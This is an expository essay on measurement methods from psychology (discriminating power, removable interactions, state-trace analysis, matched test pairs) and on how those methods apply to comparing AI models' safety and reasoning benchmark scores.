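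The 10% figure depends on the range of tests in the simulation. True-score variance worked better for some kinds of test than others, and it could do better for two tests of the same length and format. Even so, Kang and MacDonald concluded that discriminating power depends on a complicated interaction of a test's properties, which true-score variance alone estimates poorly. Their result doesn't undermine the Chapmans' argument that unequal tests create false deficits, but it means that a researcher who followed the Chapmans' 1978 advice and compared true-score variances could still have reported a false deficit. Matching tests on several properties at once is more thorough but has its own difficulties.

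### When a weak test hides a real deficit

The same mechanism can also conceal a specific deficit. Suppose the two tests in the worked example swap roles, so that the target has a discrimination of 0.5 and the control has one of 2, and this time B has a specific deficit, with an s of −1. On the target, A scores 56% and B scores 32%, a gap of 24 points. On the control, which the deficit doesn't affect, B trails by 46 points. The evaluator would conclude that B was relatively strong in the capability where it has the deficit. The two gaps would be equal only if B's s fell to about −3.9.

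Psychologists have studied a case of this kind with the N-back task, a popular measure of working memory. A participant sees a series of items, such as words, and decides whether each one matches the one N steps earlier. In the 1-back version, the participant compares each item with the one immediately before it, and in the 2-back version, with the one two steps back. The number of steps is called the load, and a higher load means more to keep in mind.

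In *Evidence of Systematic Attenuation in the Measurement of Cognitive Deficits in Schizophrenia*, Thomas, Patt and colleagues (2017) gave the task to 42 undergraduates, 25 other healthy adults from the community, 33 outpatients with schizophrenia and 17 inpatients. To see what made an item hard, they varied the load, the number of syllables in the words and how long each word appeared. Their analysis combined item response theory with signal detection theory, which measures how well people can distinguish matches and non-matches separately from how readily they answer "match". Load and the type of item were the strongest predictors of difficulty.

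The task's difficulty suited the patients well, but most versions were too easy for the healthy participants, so the task measured the patients more precisely. An item adds precision in proportion to P(1 − P), where P is the person's chance of passing it, so it adds the most when that chance is 50%. If an item has a discrimination of 1 and is three units too easy for someone, that person has a 95% chance of passing, and it takes between five and six such items to provide as much precision as one item of the right difficulty.

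Thomas and colleagues then simulated common versions of the task, which use mostly 1-back and 2-back items. These versions were unreliable and reduced the effect size by as much as 50%. By the square-root rule, halving an effect size corresponds to a reliability of 0.25. The 50% figure is the worst simulated result, and the inpatient group was small, so it would be wrong to double every published N-back deficit. But a reduction of that size could reverse a comparison. Suppose patients were truly 1.5 standard deviations below healthy people in working memory and 1 below in everything else. An N-back task that halved the effect would show a deficit of 0.75, while a control test with a reliability of 0.9 would show 0.95, so working memory would look less impaired than their other abilities when it was actually the most impaired.

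Low reliability also makes any deficit harder to detect. In Meyer's example, where a reliability of 0.5 reduced the effect size from 0.67 to 0.47, a researcher would need about twice as many participants to have the same chance of finding the difference.

Safety benchmarks on which nearly every model does well, such as the three easier HELM Safety sets, resemble the easy N-back. Suppose a model of average ability has a specific deficit of one unit, and the test has a discrimination of 1. If other average models pass 95% of the items, this one will pass 88%, a shortfall of 7 points. If they pass 50%, it will pass 27%, and the same deficit will produce a shortfall of 23 points. An evaluator who compared the 7-point shortfall with a 10-point gap on a reasoning test might well conclude that the model had no specific safety deficit.

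## Interactions that depend on the scale of measurement

Two tests can have the same discrimination and still show different gaps between the same two models, because one test is easier than the other. Suppose again that model A has an ability of 1, model B has an ability of 0, and neither has a specific deficit. Every item on both tests has a discrimination of 1. The difficulty is 0 on the target test and −3 on the control test. There are several ways to express how far B trails:

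| | Target test (b = 0) | Control test (b = −3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 73.1% | 98.2% |
| Model B | 50.0% | 95.3% |
| Gap in percentage points | 23 | 3 |
| B's failures for each failure of A | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Gap in log-odds | 1 | 1 |

B trails A by many more percentage points on the target than on the control. But the ratio of B's failure rate to A's is higher on the control, where B fails 4.7% of the items and A fails 1.8%. In log-odds, B is equally far behind on both.

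The odds of passing are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. On the target, A's odds are about 2.7 to 1 and B's are 1 to 1. On the control, A's are about 55 to 1 and B's are about 20 to 1. A's odds are therefore 2.7 times B's on both tests, and taking the natural logarithm turns this ratio into a difference of 1, a unit called the logit. The two-parameter formula shows why this works. Rearranged, it becomes:

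ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(ability − b)

When we subtract B's log-odds from A's, b cancels, leaving a × (A's ability − B's ability). An interaction is removable if it disappears when we convert the scores to another scale that keeps their order. The 20-point interaction in the table is removable because it disappears in log-odds.

### Loftus's argument

Measurement theorists already knew about this problem, but the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus thought memory researchers too often ignored it. In *On interpretation of interactions* (1978), he imagined an experiment that tests people's recall after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions. Recall falls further under the second condition, so a researcher would probably report that people forget faster under it. But the researcher cares about recall only because it reflects something unobserved, which Loftus called the quality of the stored information.

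Loftus drew four curves that could relate quality to the chance of recall, all with higher quality meaning better recall. The same recall data imply different changes in quality depending on which curve is used. If the relationship is a straight line, quality falls faster under the second condition, as recall does. The other three curves flatten towards the top. With one of them, the interaction in quality remains. With another it disappears, and with the last it reverses, so that quality falls more slowly under the second condition.

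Driving is another example. Over 100 kilometres, speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometres an hour saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. The increase is 10 kilometres an hour in both cases, so starting speed and speeding up interact when the outcome is measured as travel time but not when it is measured as speed.

Loftus concluded that if we know only that scores rise with the underlying quantity, we can interpret an interaction only if it crosses over, meaning that the order of two conditions reverses. The same limit applies to S-shaped curves, like those of item response theory, unless we know their exact form. Knowing the rough shape helps a little. A curve that flattens towards the top can shrink a gap between high scores but can't widen it, so the flattening can't explain a gap that is wider among high scores.

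### A survey 33 years later

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, checked whether psychologists knew that changing the scale of measurement can remove some interactions. None of the 14 introductory statistics textbooks they examined mentioned it. They also showed graphs of invented results to 100 people, mostly students and professors of psychology. In one example, a fictional Dr Doyle finds that a longer delay lowers young adults' recall by more than older adults', and concludes that delay affects young people's long-term memory more. Only four of the 100 participants recognized a removable interaction when they explained their answers, although the researchers had recruited some participants at a seminar on formal models.

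Published research was not much better. The 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging* contained 66 significant interactions between two factors with two levels each. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified only four as nonremovable, and none of the volume's articles cited Loftus.

They did not object to conclusions about the scores themselves. It is useful to know that, over a week, older people forget more of what they learned, whatever the reason. A company that wants to know how many harmful requests a model will let through should look at percentages. Problems arise when someone treats a difference in percentages as a difference in ability.

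### Ceilings, floors and rounding

The control test in the table has a ceiling effect because both models score so close to 100% that there is little room for a gap. A floor effect is the reverse. For example, weak models all score near 25% on questions with four options because they are guessing.

Log-odds stretch the scale near the ceiling, but they add no information to the test results. If each test has 250 items, the one-logit gap has a standard error of about 0.2 on the target and 0.6 on the control. If A failed three control items instead of five, its log-odds would rise by half a logit, and if it failed none, they would be infinite.

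Guessing also distorts the conversion to logits. Suppose two tests have a discrimination of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 2, and a model that doesn't know an answer guesses correctly a quarter of the time. A and B will then differ by 0.86 logits on the easier test and 0.47 on the harder one, even though the gap in their abilities is the same. An evaluator who knows the guessing rate can subtract the lucky guesses before converting the scores. Mixing easy and hard items in one test causes a similar distortion, which is harder to correct from the total score alone.

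Rounding can create an interaction too. Suppose a language model rates how anxious fictional people are. Its rating before rounding is 2.0 for a reference person, 2.3 for someone who differs only in gender, 2.3 for someone who differs only in religion, and 2.6 for someone who differs in both. The two effects add up. If the model has to answer in whole numbers, the ratings become 2, 2, 2 and 3, and the model seems to react only to the combination.

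Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, measured how much this matters in audits for bias against people with particular combinations of identities. They built artificial data sets, each with 738 combinations and no real interactions, so any combination an audit flagged was a false alarm. Their own method, which compares each combination with the sum of its separate effects, averaged 0.09 false alarms per data set on unrounded answers. With answers rounded to a questionnaire scale, it raised at least one false alarm in 20% of the data sets, though they had designed it to do so in no more than 5%. The other published methods they tried did so in at least 73%. The same kind of problem is likely when safety evaluators have a language model grade answers from 1 to 5, although its size will depend on the scale and the spread of the grades.

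### Why a new scale does not fix unequal discrimination

In log-odds, the gap between two models equals the test's discrimination multiplied by the difference in their abilities, so the gap is still larger on a test with higher discrimination. In the earlier example with discriminations of 2 and 0.5, the gaps of 46 and 12 points become 2 and 0.5 in log-odds, still a ratio of four to one.

In that example, the target gap would remain larger than the control gap on any other order-preserving scale. The control scores, 56.2% and 43.8%, both lie between the target scores of 73.1% and 26.9%, and they would stay between them however we stretched or squeezed the scale.

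This interaction even counts as a crossover under Loftus's rule, because the target is the easier test for A and the harder one for B. But the rule assumes that the same curve turns ability into scores on both tests, and tests with different discriminations have different curves. When comparing two tests, we should therefore check whether the models change rank between them, and ignore whether the easier test differs between models.

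The four scores at the beginning, where A got 73% on both tests and B got 50% and 62%, are a similar case. No change of scale can equalize the gaps if A's two scores are exactly equal. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such interactions "borderline nonremovable" because they depend on an exact equality, which a nonsignificant difference can't establish. But even if A's scores were exactly equal, unequal discrimination could explain the pattern.

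With three models and three tests, we can sometimes rule out every change of scale even though no two models swap places. These scores come from an example of Loftus's, with models and tests in place of the original factors:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong model | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Middling model | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Weak model | 10% | 35% | 55% |

There is no scale on which every one of these scores is the sum of the model's strength and the test's easiness. If there were one, strong + test 2 > middling + test 3, because the strong model's score on test 2 is higher than the middling model's on test 3. Likewise, middling + test 1 > weak + test 2. If we add the two inequalities and cancel the shared terms, we get strong + test 1 > weak + test 3. But the strong model scored 50% on test 1, which is lower than the weak model's 55% on test 3.

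Unequal difficulty alone can't produce these scores. But the models rank in the same order on all three tests, so a single ability can still produce them if each test has its own response curve.

### Reversals

Suppose A beats B on the target test. If only one ability affects the scores, and more of it always means a higher score, A must have more of that ability and so must also beat B on the control. This holds regardless of the tests' difficulty, discrimination or scale. So if A is truly better on one test and truly worse on the other, a single ability can't explain the results.

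An observed reversal may not be real, because two models with equal true scores on both tests will appear to swap places about half the time by chance. With 250 items per test and scores near 50%, the gap between two models has a standard error of about 4.5 points. An evaluator would want each model to lead by about 9 points on one of the tests, and by more if they searched many pairs of models for a reversal. A reversal like the one Luo and colleagues found between two Llama models is much stronger evidence of a specific deficit than a difference between two gaps.

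A weak model will rarely beat a much stronger one on anything, so a real deficit often produces no reversal. Model B trails A on both tests and would do so with or without a safety deficit. Comparing B with a model closer to its strength can help. B scored 62% on the reasoning test and 50% on the safety test. Suppose model C scores 55% on reasoning and 60% on safety. If the tests are long enough to make both differences reliable, B and C must differ in something besides general ability. B might have a deficit or C might be unusually safe, and the evaluator would need results from more models to find out which.

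The argument fails if the same quality raises one score and lowers the other. For example, a model that is more inclined to refuse will do better on harmful requests and worse on harmless ones, so models that differ only in that inclination will swap places. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a stricter criterion, reversed association, that covers this case. It requires one pair of conditions in which both scores change in the same direction and another pair in which they change in opposite directions. If one model beats another on both kinds of request, while two other models swap places, the four models can't differ only in their inclination to refuse.

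### Double dissociations

Neuropsychologists have long used a related pattern to study the effects of brain damage. A patient who does badly on one task but normally on another shows a single dissociation, which could arise just because the first task has more discriminating power. If a second patient shows the opposite pattern, the two together form a double dissociation. This looks like much better evidence than a single dissociation, since neither task can be the more sensitive one for everybody.

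But Dunn and Kirsner pointed out that a single process can mimic a double dissociation too. Ceilings and floors are one way this can happen. Here are the scores that models with different amounts of one ability would get on an easy test and a hard test, both with a discrimination of 2:

| Ability | Easy test (b = −2) | Hard test (b = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 12% | 0% |
| −1 | 88% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 12% |
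| 3 | 100% | 88% |

Suppose one training method raises a weak model's ability from −3 to −1, and another raises a strong model's ability from 1 to 3. Both methods improve the same ability, but the first seems to improve only what the easy test measures, and the second only what the hard test measures. The table contains no reversals, where one model beats another on one test but loses to it on the other, so it provides no evidence of a second ability.

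### State-trace analysis

The psychologist Donald Bamber introduced a more general method, state-trace analysis, in 1979. It plots each experimental condition, or each model, as a point, with the score on one test on the horizontal axis and the score on the other on the vertical axis. If both scores depend on one ability and rise with it, the points all lie on one rising curve, which may bend in any way. The models in the last table would trace a curve that runs along the bottom of the plot and then climbs the right-hand side. A reversal puts one point below and to the right of another, and no rising curve can pass through both.

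*Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (Stephens, Matzke and Hayes, 2019) applied the method to experiments that other psychologists had cited as key evidence for separate intuitive and reflective types of thinking. In one experiment, people judged whether arguments were logically valid. Time pressure made them rely more on whether the conclusion was believable and less on whether it followed. The original researchers took this as a sign of two processes, but the points lay very close to a single rising curve.

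Most of the papers had not reported how much people's scores varied, so Stephens and colleagues had to assume a value. With a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they considered optimistic, six of their 16 tests rejected a single underlying variable. With 0.2 or 0.3, none did. This shows that much of the original evidence depended on treating the scores as a linear measure of the underlying process. People may still have more than one type of thinking, because noisy data can hide a real departure from the curve.

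Ashby and Bamber later argued in *State trace analysis* (2022) that these plots can show how many quantities vary but not how many systems or processes there are. Their example is a ball fired from a cannon. Its maximum height and its time in the air both depend only on its initial upward speed, so a plot of one against the other is a single curve. A ball that stays up for 4 seconds reaches about 20 metres, whatever its direction. The horizontal distance it travels also depends on its horizontal speed, so a plot of distance against time fills a region.

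Two quantities vary, but people could reasonably disagree about how many processes there are. One person might say one, because Newton's laws explain the whole flight. Another might count the gunpowder, which sets the speed, and the barrel's angle, which sets the direction. A third might count the vertical and horizontal motions.

In an earlier article, *Is state-trace analysis an appropriate tool*, Ashby went further and argued that no plot reveals even the number of varying quantities without additional information. The difference comes from assumptions about how the quantities affect the scores, and an example from Kadlec and van Rooij's *Beyond Existence* helps show why these assumptions matter. Suppose a process p raises a score directly but also has a side effect that lowers it, so that the score is p − p². The score rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. A model with a p of 0.8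 would score 0.16, while a model with a p of 0.5 would score 0.25. On a control test without the side effect, the model with the higher p would score higher. The models' ranking would reverse between the tests even though a single cause, such as their size, could account for every difference between them.

We cannot infer from a reversal what the second factor is, or even that it is independent of the first. It could be a missing safety skill, a side effect of scale or something trivial. For example, the two Mistral models that led on different questions about humour seemed to differ mainly in which answer letter they chose more often.

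### A search benchmark on three scales

*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of both a difference between gaps and a reversal. The researchers studied MathNet-Retrieve, a benchmark in which a search model must find another version of a given maths problem among 117,088 documents. A language model wrote the correct documents, and the researchers suspected that a search model could score well by learning that writing style instead of learning to recognize equivalent problems.

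They trained two copies of the same model on 6,145 examples each. They generated the examples for one copy with the benchmark's own prompt, and for the other they used examples that algebra software had verified, with no language model involved. They then tested both copies on the benchmark and on real duplicates, which were competition problems that different countries had printed in different languages.

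The first copy put the correct document at the top for 62.4% of the benchmark's easiest queries, compared with 17.1% for the second. On the real duplicates, the scores were 66.3% and 56.5%. The first copy's lead fell from 45.3 points to 9.7, a drop of about 79%. Economists call this comparison a difference-in-differences, and it is the same calculation as an interaction.

One remedy that Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest is to try several plausible scales. The average scores in the paper are enough to do this:

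| Scale | Lead on the benchmark | Lead on real duplicates | Share of the lead that disappears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage points | 45.3 | 9.7 | 79% |
| Log-odds | 2.09 | 0.41 | 80% |
| Share of the second copy's errors avoided | 55% | 22% | 59% |

The lead shrinks on every scale, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size depends on the scale. The same four scores could give either 80% or 60% as the share of the lead that was specific to the benchmark.

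The study also contains a reversal that doesn't depend on the scale and that one general search ability can't explain. A third copy, trained on rewrites from an unrelated prompt and some of the verified examples, trailed the first by 15.5 points on the benchmark but led it by 11.8 points on the real duplicates. The 95% intervals for both differences exclude zero.

Other differences between the copies are less clear. All the training was in English, so the first copy might have lost more of its ability to match problems across languages. On a smaller set of duplicates within one language, it scored 7.1 points higher than the third copy, but this difference is too uncertain to be evidence for or against that explanation. The comparison with the original model, before any of this training, is firmer. The original model scored only 8.3% on the benchmark, far below the first copy, but it scored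 higher on both sets of duplicates, by 84.7% to 66.3% across languages and 62.4% to 46.3% within one.

### Damaged language models

Researchers have also begun to damage language models deliberately and test them for selective deficits, as neuropsychologists test patients. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set some of the weights in five small models to zero. In some trials they damaged the attention components, which carry information between words, and in others the feed-forward components, which process each word's information separately. Another language model checked the damaged models' writing for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

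Feed-forward damage was only slightly worse overall, with at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses, compared with 56.8% after attention damage. Feed-forward damage shifted the writing towards vague, formulaic and off-topic text, while attention damage disproportionately affected fluency and word forms.

Roll and colleagues then compared cases with a similar total number of symptoms, and the difference in profile remained. This is a strong control because, if all the symptoms increased with one general amount of damage, equal totals would mean equal damage and therefore equal rates of every symptom. When the totals are equal but the profiles differ, there must be a reversal, with one kind of damage producing more of some symptoms and less of others than another kind does.

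The weak point is the assumption that every symptom increases with damage. Some lesions reduced the output to little more than punctuation, which left few opportunities for grammatical mistakes. The researchers' separate comparison of responses of similar length makes this explanation less likely, though it may not rule it out.

There was also a floor effect in a model with 7 billion parameters. Damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, so this test could not show whether the two kinds of damage had different effects. The difference reappeared when several layers were damaged at once.

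Even a clear reversal would not show that a model has separate modules for separate language skills. Roll and colleagues cite 1993 work in which David Plaut and Tim Shallice damaged small neural networks to different degrees and got crossed deficits without separate modules.

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, specified in advance where a deficit should appear. They added noise to a model that names pictures and compared its errors with those of 88 patients with aphasia on the same 175 pictures. Because the model has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word, they predicted that it would resemble patients in errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", but not in errors like "mat" for "cat" or in invented words.

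For six of the eight response types, pictures that were hard for patients tended to be hard for the model too, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. For the two types expected to differ, "mat" errors and invented words, the correlations were only 0.11 and 0.08.

Unequal reliability could produce the same result, because rare errors give noisier rates and noise lowers correlations. The researchers acknowledged a version of this problem when they wrote that a split between frequent and rare errors would refute their explanation. But noise would have to be extreme to account for the whole difference. To reduce a true correlation of 0.4 to 0.1, the patients' error rates would need a reliability of about 0.06, even if the model's rates had no error. The boundary between the two groups of correlations is less certain, because with 175 pictures, the gap between the lowest of the six higher correlations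 (0.32) and the higher of the other two (0.11) is only about two standard errors.

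## Matching the target test and the control test

Chapman and Chapman proposed giving the target test and the control test the same discriminating power. A group that is only weaker in general should then trail by the same amount on both, so any larger gap on the target test needs another explanation. In 1973, they advised researchers to match the two tests on reliability, the shape of the score distribution, and the mean, variance and shape of the item difficulty distribution.

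### Building a matched pair

Two existing tests will rarely agree on all of this, so researchers usually have to construct a pair:

1. Write far more items for each test than the final versions need.
2. Give all the items to a reference group that does not include the group under study.
3. Select items from each pool until the two tests agree.
4. Give the selected tests to new people of the same kind as the reference group, and check that the tests still agree.
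5. Give both tests to the group under study and to a comparison group.

The pools have to be large because many items will be unusable. Suppose the target items have pass rates of around 50%, while the control items average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Only about 6% of the control items will fall within 5 points of 50%, so researchers would have to write about 660 control items to find 40 usable ones.

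If the reference group included patients, matching could remove part of the deficit researchers want to measure. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points on both tests, among healthy people and among patients. The patients trail by 10 points on the control and by 20 on the target, where they have a specific deficit. In a mixed group that is half patients, the variance is 10² plus the square of half the gap, or 125 on the control and 200 on the target. To equalize these variances, the researchers would have to choose target items that spread scores less, which would shrink the patients' gap on the target from 20 points to about 16.

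### Why the tests must agree in so many ways

Psychologists often estimate reliability with coefficient alpha, which measures how far a test's items agree about who is strong and who is weak. For a test of k items, it is:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

An item that a share p of people pass has a variance of p(1 − p). If the items had nothing in common, the variance of the total scores would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be zero. The more the items agree, the further the totals spread out and the higher alpha gets. Rearranging the formula shows why the tests have to match on difficulty as well as reliability:

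variance of the total scores = sum of the item variances / (1 − α(k − 1)/k)

Two tests with the same number of items, the same pass rates and the same alpha must therefore have the same observed variance, and so the same true-score variance. If only one of these properties matches, the true-score variance can be very different. Here are three tests of 40 items each:

| Pass rate of every item | Alpha | Observed variance | True-score variance |
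| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.8 | 45 | 36 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 24 | 14 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 16 | 13 |

The difficulty distributions of the two tests must also match in shape, not just in mean and variance. Suppose every item on two tests has a discrimination of 2. On the first test, half the items have a difficulty of −1 and half have a difficulty of 1. On the second, four fifths have a difficulty of −0.5 and one fifth have a difficulty of 2. Both tests have a mean difficulty of 0 and a variance of 1. But a person of ability −1 scores 24 percentage points below a person of ability 0 on the first test and 37 points below on the second, because most items on the second test have a difficulty halfway between the two people's abilities.

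Comparing the distributions of total scores can reveal mismatches that the averages don't show. For example, one test might have a cluster of people with perfect scores and the other a long tail of low ones. The low range deserves particular attention because the group under study will probably score there. A healthy reference group has the fewest members in that range, so researchers need a large reference group to match the tests well there.

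### Checking the match on new people

Researchers who select items by their results are partly selecting on luck. Suppose 100 people try the control items from the earlier example, whose true pass rates average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The measured pass rates have a chance error of about 5 points. An item with a measured pass rate of 50% is probably hard, but its measured rate is probably also too low by chance, and the true pass rates of such items average about 54%. If researchers select these items to match a target test whose items needed no such selection, the two tests will match in the original 100 people, but the control will be about 4 points easier for anyone else.

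The same thing happens to discrimination, which is harder to estimate than a pass rate. Items that discriminated especially well in one sample will usually discriminate less well in the next. Checking the match on the original sample can't reveal either error, because the researchers chose the items to match on those results.

A 1975 study used digit-span tests, in which people try to recall a string of numbers. The researchers suspected that earlier evidence of distractibility in schizophrenia was an artifact of discriminating power. They built two tests that mixed irrelevant numbers with the relevant ones, one with shorter strings and one with longer, and paired each with a test that had no distractors. They matched each pair on alpha and on the mean and variance of difficulty in 100 people without schizophrenia, then checked the match on another 50. These 150 people were prison inmates,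 hospital attendants and undergraduates.

Nineteen patients with chronic schizophrenia showed a differential deficit on the longer distractor test but not on the shorter one. The researchers suggested that distraction interferes with how patients organize material in short-term memory, which presumably matters more for long strings. The deficit on the longer test is better evidence than the apparent absence of one on the shorter test, because a study with 19 patients and 50 healthy people would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about half the time.

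### Matching two AI benchmarks

Suppose evaluators suspect that one developer's models are specifically poor at refusing harmful requests, and want a matched control test of reasoning problems. They could run other developers' models on a thousand harmful requests and a thousand reasoning problems, select 200 of each, and check the match on models not used in the selection.

Evaluators can give each model thousands of items, but they have few models to test. Suppose they have 40 models and scores on the two tests correlate at 0.7. Even if the observed variances are identical, the variances in the wider population of models could plausibly differ by a factor of about 1.6. A model with only a general weakness might then trail by 25 points on one test and 20 on the other. With 192 models, the largest number in the study of safety benchmarks by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the factor would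 fall to about 1.2. The evaluators would also have to set some of those models aside for the check.

These figures assume that the models are independent, but many models are fine-tuned versions of one another or come from the same developer and share training data. Statisticians adjust for such clusters by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each cluster and r is the correlation within it. If 192 models came in families of eight, and results on an item correlated at 0.7 within a family, the models would give about as precise an estimate of the item's pass rate as 33 independent models. The standard error of a 50% pass rate would be about 9 percentage points instead of under 4.

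Related models can also spoil the check on new test-takers. If the evaluators select items using one version of a model and check the match on another version, many of the chance results will repeat. They should use each model family for either the selection or the check, not both.

Reference groups of models also go out of date quickly. The frontier models of March 2026 scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, so their results gave almost no information about which of its environments were harder. A match based on those results would have been useless for comparing the much stronger models of September.

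Two well-matched tests may not stay matched as models change. Developers might train the next generation of models heavily on harmful requests while doing nothing that helps with the chosen reasoning problems, which would make only the requests easier. The evaluators could match the tests again using newer models, but they would have to change some of the items, which would make it harder to compare results across years.

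Matching on the Chapmans' list also doesn't equalize how strongly each test depends on general ability. If the refusal test depends on it less than the reasoning test does, a weak model should trail by less on the refusal test. Equal gaps would then suggest a specific deficit in refusal, but the evaluators would conclude that there was none. To prevent this, they would also have to match the two tests on their correlation with general ability, as measured by other benchmarks.

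### A larger deficit on the less discriminating test

Evaluators don't always need to match the two tests fully. Suppose a model trailed by 12 points on a test with more discriminating items and by 46 on a test with less discriminating ones. Unequal discrimination couldn't explain this result, because it would tend to produce a larger gap on the more discriminating test. Silverstein lists a larger gap on the less discriminating task among the conditions under which a differential deficit is meaningful.

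Lesh, Westphal and colleagues (2013), in *Proactive and reactive cognitive control and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex dysfunction*, used this argument with 54 healthy people and 43 patients within a year of their first psychotic episode. They distinguished proactive control (preparing for a demand before it arrives) from reactive control (dealing with it once it arrives). They expected the patients to have more trouble with proactive control.

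The AX-CPT is a task used to measure proactive control. Participants see one letter and then another, and should press the target button for an X only if it follows an A. Most trials are AX, so people get into the habit of pressing the target button when they see an X. On a BX trial, where a different letter comes before the X, they have to keep that letter in mind and resist the habit.

Reactive control was measured with the Stroop task, in which participants name the ink colour of a printed word. They are used to reading words, so they have to stop themselves from answering "red" when the word RED appears in green. These incongruent trials were infrequent and uncued, so they were difficult to prepare for.

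The researchers calculated one score per task, combining accuracy on the frequent trials with accuracy on the trials that demand more control. Patients had a larger deficit on the AX-CPT than on the other task, and the interaction was significant (p = 0.010). After the researchers rescaled both scores to the same spread and limited the influence of outliers, the interaction was only just significant (p slightly below 0.05).

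They then estimated the true-score variance of each type of trial from the healthy group alone:

| | AX-CPT | Stroop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent trials | 23.86 (AX) | 22.81 (congruent) |
| Trials that demand more control | 2.74 (BX) | 15.76 (incongruent) |

True-score variance was about equal for the frequent trials, but it was more than five times as large for the Stroop task's incongruent trials as for the AX-CPT's BX trials. If the patients were only weaker in general, they should have shown a larger deficit on the Stroop task. Lesh and colleagues concluded that differences in measurement properties were unlikely to fully explain why the patients had more trouble with the AX-CPT.

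The fivefold difference makes this argument look stronger than it is. The interaction was based on both types of trial, and adding their variances gives 26.6 for the AX-CPT and 38.6 for the Stroop task, a ratio of about 1.5. This assumes that people's true scores on the two types of trial are unrelated. The ratio still supports the researchers' conclusion, but much less strongly.

Low variance among healthy people can also be misleading if nearly all of them find the trials easy. For example, if only people with ability above −2 pass an item, about 2% of a healthy group with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 fail it, so the variance is tiny. In a group two standard deviations weaker, half fail, a gap of 48 points. If the threshold is 0 instead, the variance among healthy people is 11 times as large, but the gap is still 48 points.

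If the weaker group is only one standard deviation behind, the gaps are 14 and 34 points, and the variance among healthy people correctly predicts which is larger. Patients with schizophrenia are typically about one standard deviation behind, so this problem probably doesn't overturn the study's result. Separately, *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* found that true-score variance is a weak guide to discriminating power.

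Some other evidence does not depend on the size of the gaps. Patients who did worse on the AX-CPT had more severe symptoms of disorganization, but Stroop performance showed no such association. If the AX-CPT were the less discriminating task, we would expect it to have the weaker association with symptoms. Healthy people also showed more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in holding goals in mind, during the AX-CPT than during the Stroop task, but patients did not.

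Safety evaluators could use the same argument by choosing a control that depends more strongly on general ability than the target does. A larger gap on the target would then be good evidence of a specific deficit, but they could conclude very little from a smaller gap, because a control that depends strongly enough on general ability can hide even a large deficit.

### Whether matching changes what a test measures

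In February 2001, the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* published two articles with opposing views on matching, along with a reply from the Chapmans. In *A process-oriented approach for averting confounds resulting from general performance deficiencies*, Knight and Silverstein (2001) accepted the Chapmans' account of the problem but argued that matching inevitably confounds the mental processes that the tests measure.

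In digit-span tests, for example, distractors make a string of numbers harder to recall, so a test without distractors has to be made harder in some other way to match. The simplest way is to use longer strings, but then the tests differ in memory load as well as distraction. If patients do worse on the test with distractors, it is less clear why.

Matching could also change what a safety test measures. To make one of the easier HELM Safety sets as hard as reasoning problems that half of all models fail, evaluators would have to keep only the prompts that models most often get wrong. Those might be the prompts whose harmful purpose is best disguised. The new test would then measure skill at recognizing disguised requests, and a developer could mistake a lack of that skill for a willingness to help criminals.

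Matching difficulty would defeat the purpose of some experiments. Uhlhaas and Silverstein (2003), in *Can Gestalt Psychology Inform the Search for the Etiology of Schizophrenia?*, point out that researchers often vary difficulty deliberately to see what affects a particular process, for instance by showing an image for a shorter time. If they chose easier images for the shorter times, they would cancel out the effect they wanted to study. Similarly, an evaluator testing whether models lose track of instructions as documents get longer would hide the effect of length by using easier instructions in the longer documents.

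Knight and Silverstein also questioned the assumption that a more reliable test separates groups better, citing evidence that changes in reliability can either increase or decrease the difference between groups. Suppose patients score 1 point lower than controls on a short test, and true scores and errors both have a variance of 1 in each group. The reliability is 0.5, and the effect size is 1/√2, or 0.71. Now suppose a new version also measures familiarity with puzzles, which varies between people but has the same average in both groups, so the gap stays at 1 point. If this adds 2 to the true-score variance in each group, the reliability rises to 0.75, but the effect size falls to 1/√4, or 0.5.

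This example is compatible with the Chapmans' argument as long as the true scores on both tests reflect the same general ability. It shows that reliability alone can't guarantee a match, because a test can reliably measure something unrelated to the difference between the groups.

### Predicting a pattern of results

Knight and Silverstein's alternative is to start from a well-established theory of a mental process and predict a pattern of results that a generalized deficit would not produce. Uhlhaas and Silverstein describe four ways to do this, which Knight set out in 1984. Researchers can show that patients are competent at a particular process, or that an impairment gives them an advantage on some task. They can also predict that patients' relative performance on two tasks will be the reverse of healthy people's, or predict a profile of results across many tasks.

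Evidence of a specific deficit is especially convincing when the impaired group does better on a test, because general weakness shouldn't improve anyone's score. In 1980, Place and Gilmore reported that patients with schizophrenia were better than healthy people at counting lines in a briefly flashed display, and Uhlhaas and Silverstein list three replications. The explanation is that patients have trouble with perceptual organization, the process that combines separate elements into a whole. Grouping the lines makes them harder to count, so people who group less can count better.

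Safety evaluators could look for similar advantages. Suppose they think a model does poorly on a set of coded messages because of a specific inability to read ciphers. That model should be less likely to help with a harmful request written in cipher than an equally cautious model that can read it. General weakness would not predict this advantage if the model was worse at refusing ordinary harmful requests.

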